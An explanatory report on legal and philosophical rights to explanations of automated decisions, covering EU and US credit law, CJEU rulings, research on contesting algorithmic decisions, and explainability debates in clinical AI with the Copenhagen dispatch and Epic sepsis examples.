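Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the organisation must let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see their data and, for decisions of this kind, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

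For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this included a right to have a particular decision explained. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) traces the dispute to the fact that the word "explanation" appears in a recital (part of the preamble) and not in the articles. Wachter and Mittelstadt, writing with Luciano Floridi in 2017, argued that people could therefore demand only a general account of how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

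The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since decided two cases about credit scores. The first (CJEU, 2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it a negative report on her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

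If SCHUFA had been right about that, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the lender could not have explained a score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court closed this gap by holding that a score is a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused applicants with a poor score. An organisation therefore can't assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because an employee signs the final letter. If that employee nearly always follows the score, the score may count as the decision.

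In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation should cover. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

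An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have had to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU did not adopt this list, but it held that CK had a right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result in her case. The company had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from giving an explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data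 would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" make it a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful, so a company that sends a plausible but false account has not done its duty. Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why its real assessment differed from the result it had given CK. But CK could not tell whether a short explanation was true just by reading it. The judgment offers an indirect remedy when a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data. The company must then give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

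An authority can therefore compare the explanation with the formula without making the formula public. Getting that far takes persistence. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the CJEU gave its answer in February 2025.

Lenders in the EU must also follow the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask a person to review the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if the decision is not solely automated, so much of the argument in the SCHUFA case does not arise. The directive does not cover loans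 secured on a home.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies beyond credit, to significant decisions that organisations base on most kinds of high-risk AI system. A person who considers that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system, rather than the vendor, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

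The EU amended the Act in 2026, which makes it unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendments kept the general date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only particular obligations and types of system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 applies only if the system is high-risk, so it is doubtful whether someone whom an employer rejects in December 2026 can rely on it yet. She can still use the GDPR if the decision was solely automated.

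### What American law requires

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but since the 1970s the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must also describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

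The official commentary on the regulation does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may list "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. This makes the decision somewhat less secret, but it doesn't explain to the applicant why her length of residence should matter.

The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for credit history. People who just passed average 24 and 13, while all applicants average 23 and 16. She falls furthest behind the first group on income, by 4 points, and furthest behind the second on credit history, by 6. A letter naming either factor as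 the main reason would be lawful and true, but she would probably try to fix whichever one it named.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, published guidance on applying these rules to complex algorithms. It said that a lender could not use the opacity of its own model as an excuse for not complying, or pick the closest reason from a sample checklist if the real reason was different. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The Act and the regulation still require specific and accurate reasons, but lenders can no longer rely on the bureau's detailed interpretation of them. If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets that person get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

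Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. It provided for a statement of the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189, so an organisation that makes decisions about people in Colorado should work from the text of SB 26-189 rather than from guides to the 2024 law.

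### What legal experts made of technical explanations

A lender could try to meet these duties with the standard methods for explaining a model. State and colleagues asked legal experts whether this would work under the GDPR. They invented a bank that used an opaque model to refuse loans. They trained the model on real German credit data, on which it was right 81.5 percent of the time. The experts took the role of the bank's internal legal adviser and judged the explanations.

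Every expert saw a plot of Shapley values averaged over many customers and two of three local explanations: Shapley values for the individual customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules (one for the actual decision and one for the opposite). The researchers approached about thirty people, nine of whom completed the questionnaire. They also held six interviews of about half an hour.

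The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not agree that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. They judged the explanations largely by whether they would help the customer use her rights, which is also how the CJEU reasoned in CK's case.

The study had nine participants, too few to show what most lawyers think. Each expert assessed explanations for a customer whom the model had rightly rejected and for one whom it had wrongly rejected, and the answers differed so little that the researchers combined them. Such a small sample could have missed a real difference, but the result is what one would expect if the explanations described the model's behaviour without indicating whether it had made a mistake.

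### Changing the next decision or overturning the last one

A rejected job applicant might learn that she would have got an interview if she had done one more internship. If she then finds an internship and applies again, she is using the explanation for recourse, which means changing something to get a different decision in future. If she had already done the internship but the company failed to record it, she instead needs contestability, the ability to show that the past decision was wrong and have it reversed.

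These aims require different information. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse depends on inputs a person can change, such as work experience. The inputs that matter most for a discrimination complaint, such as race, sex and age, are usually ones the person can't change. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both aims.

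Recourse also assumes that the decision-maker and the affected person want roughly the same thing. A bank gains if an applicant becomes a better borrower, but it may lose money or face legal action if she proves that it made a mistake, so it has a motive to choose its explanations carefully. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant called Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white. Many counterfactual methods look for the smallest change, so they would report only the missing year of experience. Kenji would then go and gain that experience without learning that he had grounds for a complaint.

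Explaining the main reason for the decision would not solve this, because race might have influenced Kenji's score less than several other inputs did and still have changed the decision.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Someone who contests a decision has to show that it was wrong by some standard. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use the decision-maker's own standards, because most disputes never reach a court and a bank can hardly object to its own principles. In their account, there are three different decisions to compare. For a loan they are:

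- with perfect foresight: approve if the applicant will in fact repay
- warranted by her inputs: approve if the true probability of repayment for people with her inputs is above the threshold
- actual: approve if the model's estimate, using the inputs on record, is above the threshold

The warranted decision can turn out badly. A bank that requires at least an 80 percent chance of repayment should approve an applicant if 90 percent of similar people repay, even though she may lose her job next year and default. An actual decision can differ from the warranted one because the model's estimate or the recorded inputs are wrong.

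Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish four things a person might be able to show. The first column gives their names for these, with the strongest at the top.

| Level | What the person shows | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about her: she would repay | Further facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true inputs warrant a different decision | Wrong inputs, or disagreement among equally good models |
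| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some case close to hers | Counterfactuals or anchors that conflict with a correct rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some case close to hers | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |

If the recorded inputs are correct, each of the lower three levels implies the ones below it. The top level is separate, since the decision to lend to the applicant who lost her job and defaulted was warranted even though it was wrong about her. Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so only the top two levels give the bank a reason to reverse a refusal.

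### Why the usual explanations stop at nearby errors

Many people have thought that explanations would help people contest decisions, because a strange explanation suggests a faulty model. Freiesleben and colleagues found a good example in a decision tree they had trained on German credit data. It refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model near one case, also gave the size of the loan a positive weight.

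This conflicts with the rules of thumb that almost identical applicants should get the same decision and that asking for slightly more money should not improve anyone's chances. If the first rule is right here, at least one of the tree's decisions was wrong, but it could be the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382. The applicant wants the bank to conclude that it should have approved both, but the bank can equally well conclude that it should have refused both.

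The researchers prove that a counterfactual can't settle this, using a model with one input, x, which runs from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the threshold is 0.5, so the bank should approve everyone above 0.5. The model has learned something else:

estimate = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

An applicant with a 20 percent chance of repaying gets an estimate of 40 percent, and the bank refuses her. She learns that an applicant with a 26 percent chance would have got an estimate of 52 percent and a loan. The model is clearly at fault, but the bank was right to refuse her, and the wrong decision would be the loan to the other applicant.

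LIME reveals even less. For an applicant at 0.6, this model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. LIME's formula would match the falling line perfectly, and anyone who knew the truth would see that the slope was wrong. Yet every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is correct, because the estimated and true probabilities in that range are all above the threshold. The slope shows only that the model's probabilities are inaccurate, and even that conclusion requires LIME's formula to fit the model closely enough.

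Anchors, a method from the researchers who created LIME, looks for conditions that are enough to keep a decision the same in nearly all similar cases. In a second, smaller tree, one such rule was to refuse applicants who had a certain kind of checking account and wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. Freiesleben and colleagues compare it with the rule of thumb that people with good savings should get long loans. Ten people in the training data fell under both rules, so the tree refused some people who should have been approved under the rule of thumb. This conflict doesn't help an applicant with poor savings. An applicant with good savings would have a case, but she could make it with the rule of thumb alone, if she could persuade the bank to accept that rule.

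Rules of thumb can also be mistaken. A bank may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old can legally borrow. People with very high incomes may have unstable self-employment, so a higher income sometimes means a higher risk.

The loan for 1,344 is an extreme example. The researchers let the tree grow without limit, and it classified about 68 percent of the test cases correctly, whereas approving everybody would have been correct in about 70 percent. They then chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The example illustrates the logic well but does not show how often such conflicts occur.

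Their proofs also don't address discrimination. If the law forbids an employer to consider race, a counterfactual showing that race alone changed the result is evidence of a breach, regardless of how likely the applicant was to do the job well. The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might be enough for CK, but this is harder to reconcile with its statement that the explanation is mainly meant to let her express her view and contest the decision. Knowing that a higher income would have changed the result would help her only if it showed her that her recorded income was wrong.

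### When equally good models disagree

Models in a Rashomon set fit a bank's data about equally well but can give different results for the same applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such differences as evidence for contesting a decision. They define the set a little more strictly than usual. The models must come from the same development process, with the same data and performance standard, and differ only in choices the developers could just as well have made differently. One example is the random seed, the number that starts the random parts of training.

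Suppose that a bank has refused an applicant, and that 3 in 10 of these equally well-founded models would have approved her. Her inputs warrant either an approval or a refusal. If they warrant an approval, the 7 in 10 models that refuse her are wrong. If they warrant a refusal, the 3 in 10 that approve her are wrong. Nobody needs to know which is the case to conclude that

chance that a model chosen this way decides wrongly ≥ the smaller of 0.3 and 0.7 = 0.3

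This assumes that her recorded inputs are correct, that the bank's model is in effect a random draw from the same process, so there is no good reason to think it better than the rest, and that the shares are accurate. If the bank trained only ten models and three approved her, the true share could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent. With 300 out of 1,000, the range would be about 27 to 33 percent. The researchers add that an estimate from a small sample will, on average, be too low.

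The 0.3 describes the bank's way of choosing a model before anyone knows which model it will get, not a 30 percent chance that this refusal was wrong. The refusal is wrong only if her inputs warrant an approval, and the calculation doesn't show how likely that is. The mistaken models could be the three that approve her. Disagreement among models is better evidence than a counterfactual because the error concerns the applicant herself and not somebody similar, but it doesn't show which models are wrong.

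Freiesleben and colleagues count this as a ground for reversing decisions. It seems safer to conclude only that the bank should have a person review her application, since an arbitrary choice may have decided it. The reviewer should also look at the models' estimates. If the threshold is 80 percent and all the estimates fall between 78 and 82, she is a borderline case by every model's estimate. If they range from 50 to 95, the bank knows very little about her and should gather more information.

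Banks may object that training many models is expensive, especially if each has to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability, but a bank can train the set once and use it for every applicant. The researchers recommend choosing the set at random and without using the applicant's data, so that a bank can't pick models that agree with the one it used.

### Wrong inputs and missing facts

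An applicant with a wrong entry on her record has a much simpler argument. A bank may count the same debt twice, or attach a court judgment to someone with the same name as the real debtor. If she can prove what the entry should have been, and the model approves her with the correct one, the bank can justify refusing her only by questioning its own model.

To make this argument she has to see the data and find out what the model does with the corrected entry. Counterfactuals are a poor way of finding such errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. She would discover the mistake if the bank told her that she needed a ratio below a certain figure and she knew that hers was already lower. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about her savings or the size of the loan. Showing Aisha her record and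 asking whether it is right would be easier and more reliable. The CJEU pointed out in CK's case that the GDPR gives people access to their data for this purpose, separately from the right to an explanation.

Sometimes the record is correct but leaves out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example in which a cheating-detection program flags a student's essay, but she has handwritten notes and earlier drafts showing that she wrote it herself. The flag may be correct given the text alone, but a teacher who also considers the drafts should reach a different conclusion. Nobody can observe in advance whether a borrower will repay, so evidence like the student's drafts comes closest to showing that a decision was wrong about the person.

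The researchers appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence, and they offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 50 percent, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than an 80 percent chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each appear to have an 85 percent chance. The bank approves them all and 30 default. Suppose further evidence would have divided them into 100 people with a 95 percent chance and 100 with a 75 percent chance. The bank would have refused the second group, 75 of whom would have repaid, and 5 people in the first group would have defaulted, so the number of wrong decisions would have risen from 30 to 80.

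The bank would still have preferred this. Its 80 percent threshold implies that it considers a default four times as bad as refusing a good borrower, and by that measure its losses would have fallen from 120 to 95. So the principle holds if we weigh the errors as the bank does. But better evidence can leave applicants as a group worse off, which is a reason to let people add facts to their own case without requiring everyone to hand over more data.

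New facts are also hard for a bank to assess. Its model has no input for them, so the applicant has to explain why they change her chances, and an employee has to judge whether she is right. This takes time, and people who are good at arguing will benefit most. Freiesleben and colleagues think new facts matter most when the model is not very accurate or the case is uncertain.

They argue that people in the EU may already have a legal claim to all this. The right to express one's point of view could cover submitting additional facts, and the right to an explanation could cover testing how different inputs would change the model's decision and learning how much similar models disagree. The two CJEU judgments support only part of this interpretation. The Court discussed access to one's data and the effect of changing it, but did not require a company to report how other models would have decided.

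### A limited number of what-if questions

Huang and Grote require less of an explanation than Freiesleben and colleagues do. It must give someone enough evidence to demand a review, but it need not prove that the decision was wrong. Even so, they conclude that a single counterfactual chosen by the organisation will often fail this test. They propose letting the affected person run a limited number of what-if queries on the model herself.

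Kenji could then ask about his race instead of hoping that the employer would mention it. He might need to ask several questions, because a model might not have changed its decision if an applicant had been white, or if she had been a man, but might have changed it if she had been both. There are seven combinations to check if the employer must not consider three yes-or-no characteristics, and 1,023 if there are ten.

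Applicants can ask only a limited number of questions, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people. They therefore have to choose their questions well. If a model has thirty yes-or-no inputs, a person who uses ten questions to change one input at a time can test only a third of the inputs and no pairs. Huang and Grote suggest starting with the most plausible suspicion or spreading the questions over different kinds of input. They would also give people a short document about the model, perhaps listing the inputs that matter most on average.

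Many people would still not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers rejected him after a personality test. To contest this, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to connect the result with his illness and show, using reports from earlier jobs, that the illness did not affect his work. Another applicant with the same result but no such reports might have had no case. Huang and Grote therefore want organisations to provide case workers, an idea from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. A case worker who had seen similar complaints might have thought of the personality test when Behm did not.

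This is a sensible way to test a suspicion, particularly about discrimination or a wrong entry. It is less useful to someone who suspects that the model is bad at judging people like her, because the answers describe only the model, and she would need to compare its predictions with what those people actually did. Case workers are also expensive, and one who works for the bank may not look hard for the bank's mistakes. No trial has yet shown that ten questions and some expert help get more wrong decisions reversed than the usual letter does.

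### What to send the applicant

A lender can combine these legal and practical points in one letter. For a refused loan, it should contain:

1. The decision, the score, the threshold, and the name of the organisation that calculated the score.
2. The data about the applicant that the model used, where each item came from, and how to correct it.
3. The main factors that counted against her, and whom the lender compared her with to identify them.
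4. Two or three changes that would have led to an approval, after running the model to confirm each one.
5. How to ask what-if questions, add facts that the model did not consider, and have a person with the power to reverse the decision review it.

The lender should list the data before the reasons. An applicant can recognize a recorded debt she doesn't owe without any training, and if she finds such a mistake, the rest of the letter may no longer apply. The lender should also label the suggested changes as advice for a future application, so that she doesn't take them as proof that the refusal was right.

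### Whether people have a moral right to an explanation

Legal rights differ from place to place, but some philosophers think that everyone is owed an explanation. In an influential 2022 paper, Vredenburgh bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to understand the rules that govern their lives so they can plan, and the decisions made about them so they can object to mistakes. Someone who understands neither can't effectively defend her own interests. The argument supports both recourse and contestability, and it doesn't depend on whether explanations make decisions more accurate.

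Huang and Grote report that critics think requiring explanations for affected people asks too much of institutions, because it would demand far more openness than people expect from service industries, public policy, or even good scientific practice. Zerilli and colleagues similarly argued that calls for explainable AI apply a double standard. Explanations can also help people manipulate their scores, and those who are already well off are usually best placed to do so.

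Other critics say that the right to an explanation is too demanding for ordinary people. Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo have argued that people can't interpret algorithmic explanations properly without knowing some statistics and something about the field in question. They would prefer independent institutions to establish that a model is safe, as in medicine, so that the public could rely on it without understanding it. Other philosophers accept that there may be a right to an explanation but doubt that self-advocacy is enough to justify it.

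Huang and Grote concede much of this, but reply that the alternatives also have a drawback, because they take away the individual's part in the process. They leave open how much it is reasonable to give up to preserve that part.

The objections are strongest against a duty to explain how an opaque model works to everyone it affects. Few people could use such an explanation, and experts can judge the model better on their behalf. The objections are weaker against a duty to provide the evidence most useful for contesting a decision. The bank can easily show Aisha her own record, and she can check it without knowing any statistics. An independent institution could test the bank's model on a million past loans and find it accurate without learning that the bank had recorded her debts wrongly.

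## Decide whether clinical decision support needs an explanation

Medicine relies heavily on the independent testing that Grote and Paulo would prefer to individual explanations. Doctors prescribe drugs without being able to describe how they work, because regulators have reviewed the trials. Some researchers think hospitals should accept clinical decision support on the same basis, and that explaining its predictions for individual patients can do harm. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

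### Explanations for individual patients

A saliency map, or heat map, shows which parts of an X-ray influenced a model's output, but the doctor has to guess what the model responded to. If she would have looked there herself, she may assume the model found what she sees. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more transparent or less biased, or to give staff good reason to trust those decisions. They advise against requiring explanations and would rely on thorough testing instead.

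Ghassemi sees more use for explanations in auditing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that she recommended them in a 2020 talk for finding a system's flaws and biases. An auditor can compare hundreds of heat maps and find a fault if many of them highlight the label in the corner of the X-ray, while a doctor with a single map that highlights a lung has nothing to compare it with.

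Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, call what doctors gain from post hoc explanations "ersatz understanding". An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output, so a doctor can believe she understands the model better than she does. Two nearly identical patients can also get different explanations, and an explanation may mislead someone investigating a mistake.

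Babic and colleagues would have regulators ask for clinical trials instead of explanations, and would let doctors rerun the model with different inputs. The second suggestion fits poorly with their criticism of post hoc explanations, because they count counterfactuals among those explanations, and rerunning the model is how one finds a counterfactual. Their objection, like Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models, is weaker against counterfactuals because a counterfactual can be exactly true.

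Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the problem with heat maps mostly applies to images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor can't tell from a heat map whether the model recognised the same kidney she did. An entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning. If an explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds it worrying, she has a specific reason to distrust that prediction.

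This is a good reply for the pneumonia model, where a doctor who sees that asthma lowered the score by 3 points can object immediately. But the attribution for a clearly named input can still be misleading, as it was for age in the earlier blood pressure example.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that opaque models are less foreign to medicine than they seem. Doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sailors who ate citrus fruit to prevent scurvy. The practice probably saved thousands of lives, although nobody at the time could explain how it worked.

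Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing theories that had not been tested in trials. London's example is radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred because they thought that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Other writers cite drugs for irregular heartbeats, which doctors gave to people who had had heart attacks in order to prevent deaths. The drugs caused more deaths instead.

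Critics of the comparison point out that a drug works the same way from year to year, while developers can change an algorithm. A model may also perform worse at another hospital. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable.

Blackman and Veerapen quote another objection, that the comparison confuses two kinds of ignorance. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. With an opaque model, she doesn't know what led to the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can still compare her patient with the people in the model's training data, as she would with the participants in a drug trial. She could then spot a patient unlike anyone in the data, but she would not discover the asthma rule, because the Pittsburgh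 data contained plenty of patients with asthma.

Cinà and colleagues think developers should use both explanations and trials. Trials are slow and expensive and often fail, so developers should first use explanations to discard implausible models. The asthma rule supports this view, because a trial might have revealed that error only through patients' deaths.

### Reliability as a ground for trust

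Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend trusting opaque models on philosophical grounds. They argue that an algorithm that makes a model transparent is itself an algorithm, so we would also need a reason to trust it. They would base trust on reliability instead. A doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it usually gives correct results. Evidence of reliability includes validation, tests of whether small changes upset the results, a record of successful use, and expert judgement.

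Durán and Jongsma's argument about transparency works against using a method such as SHAP to explain an opaque model. It is weaker against a readable model, which needs no second algorithm to explain it. They also acknowledge that even a reliable prediction does not settle what to do, since that depends on what the patient wants and on the doctor's expertise.

Pierce and colleagues reach a similar position by separating the needs of today's patient from those of future patients. Today's patient needs the best available outcome, and they think an accurate recommendation is usually enough to justify treatment. Future patients benefit if researchers learn why the recommendation works. But a model is always accurate at predicting something specific, and they cite a review of acute kidney injury models that found 44 definitions of the condition. A doctor who doesn't know which definition a model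 uses can't tell what its prediction means, however reliable it is.

### Consent and liability

Blackman and Veerapen argue that a patient can give informed consent to a treatment even if nobody can explain the recommendation, though some writers disagree. Doctors often diagnose a condition by ruling out the alternatives, or tell a patient that its cause is unknown, and nobody thinks this prevents consent. The patient needs to know the treatment's risks and benefits and what other options are available.

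They also argue that a doctor who has other evidence about the patient can explain her decision without the model's reasons, and that a doctor who has none couldn't assess those reasons anyway. This leaves out a common case in between, in which a doctor may be unable to estimate a patient's risk of death to within ten percentage points but can still recognise that asthma is a bad reason for lowering the estimate.

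Liability raises a similar problem. A doctor who follows an opaque recommendation and harms a patient can't show that the model's reasoning was sensible, and one who overrides it can't say what was wrong with that reasoning. Some authors fear that doctors will protect themselves by always doing what the software recommends. Blackman and Veerapen reply that liability depends on whether a doctor took reasonable care, given everything she knew. They compare opaque models to clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and doctors are free to depart from them.

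The reply depends on the doctor having other evidence and time to weigh it. Blackman and Veerapen accept that there are compelling reasons not to let opaque systems make clinical decisions alone. A system can come close to deciding alone if the person nominally in charge has only seconds to respond.

### When to give up some accuracy

London objects that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk. Blackman and Veerapen support this with a point from mathematics. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so

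accuracy of the best explainable model ≤ accuracy of the best model of any kind

This is true, but a hospital can choose only from the few models it can obtain, and on records like those in the pneumonia study, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate algorithms.

The most accurate model may also not produce the best care, because staff have to act on its predictions. Suppose 100 patients need urgent treatment. An opaque model identifies 90 of them and staff act on 70 percent of its alerts, so 63 get treated. A readable model identifies 85, but staff act on 80 percent of its alerts, so 68 get treated. These numbers are invented, and a hospital would have to measure how its staff respond. Ghassemi cites a study in which people were less likely to notice a model's obvious errors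 when they could see its formula.

Fairness can be a reason to accept a less accurate model. Babic and colleagues, who otherwise oppose requiring explanations, imagine a model that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines. They would use a readable model from the start, even if it were less accurate, because people competing for treatment should be able to know the rules in advance. For software that detects irregular heartbeats, they would choose accuracy.

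### An emergency-call system in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, every minute without chest compressions reduces the chance of survival. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen have to recognise a cardiac arrest from what a caller tells them. A neural network analyses the calls and displays an alert if it classifies one as a likely arrest, without indicating why.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of alerts from a machine-learning model. When the model flagged a possible arrest, a computer randomly assigned whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of confirmed arrests with alerts and 90.5 percent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also no faster with alerts.

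Yet the model detected 85.0 percent of the 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. The trial included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of those unaided. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which was impossible from that starting point, so they could have missed a small benefit.

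The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, because about 82 percent of the model's alerts were false. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent about 1,500 more ambulances. That is roughly 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised, but only a 2.7 percent increase in the total number sent.

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, considered how to develop the system with and without explanations. Their group included two of the system's initiators. Without explanations, only trials could justify using it. But for a trial to succeed, dispatchers must act on the alerts before there is any evidence that doing so helps. Amann and colleagues suggest teaching them beforehand how the system works and what its error rates mean. The developers would also have to make sure that it recognises speech in every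 Danish accent, since a dispatcher could not tell when it had got the words wrong.

With explanations, the screen might highlight the words that most influenced the alert. A dispatcher could then notice a phrase she had dismissed, or see that the model had relied on something irrelevant. She would have only seconds to read the explanation, and someone would have to check beforehand that the highlighted words were the ones the model used. Amann and colleagues conclude that without an explanation, a dispatcher can only obey the alert or ignore it, so the system doesn't really support her decision.

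That conclusion is too strong. The protocol they describe tells the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The answer is new evidence about the patient, which is more useful than evidence about the model, although a frightened caller may answer wrongly. The trial also didn't test explanations, so it can't show that dispatchers ignored alerts because the alerts lacked them. False alarms alone may have led them to do so. Another trial could compare plain alerts, alerts that highlight words, and alerts that state how often they are right.

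The Copenhagen results count against the view that accuracy is enough, because a more accurate model did not measurably improve recognition. They also support Babic and colleagues' demand for trials with the intended users, since the model's accuracy on recorded calls did not indicate that dispatchers would make so little use of it.

### What validation found in a sepsis model

Validation means comparing a model's predictions with what happened to patients whose records the developers did not use to build it. External validation does this at hospitals that were not involved in development. The best-known recent example involves a model from Epic, a company that supplies electronic health record software to many American hospitals. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.

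Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis prediction model when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own figures were between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

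Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan team also ignored scores that arrived after a clinician had intervened, since a warning is of little use by then.

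This first version was a fairly simple model, a form of logistic regression, but Epic kept it proprietary. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list this input among the possible reasons the model performed poorly. Validation revealed the poor performance, but a list of the inputs might have warned hospitals before they installed the model.

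Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the first version at all four. But to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more cases or get far more alerts than it expected.

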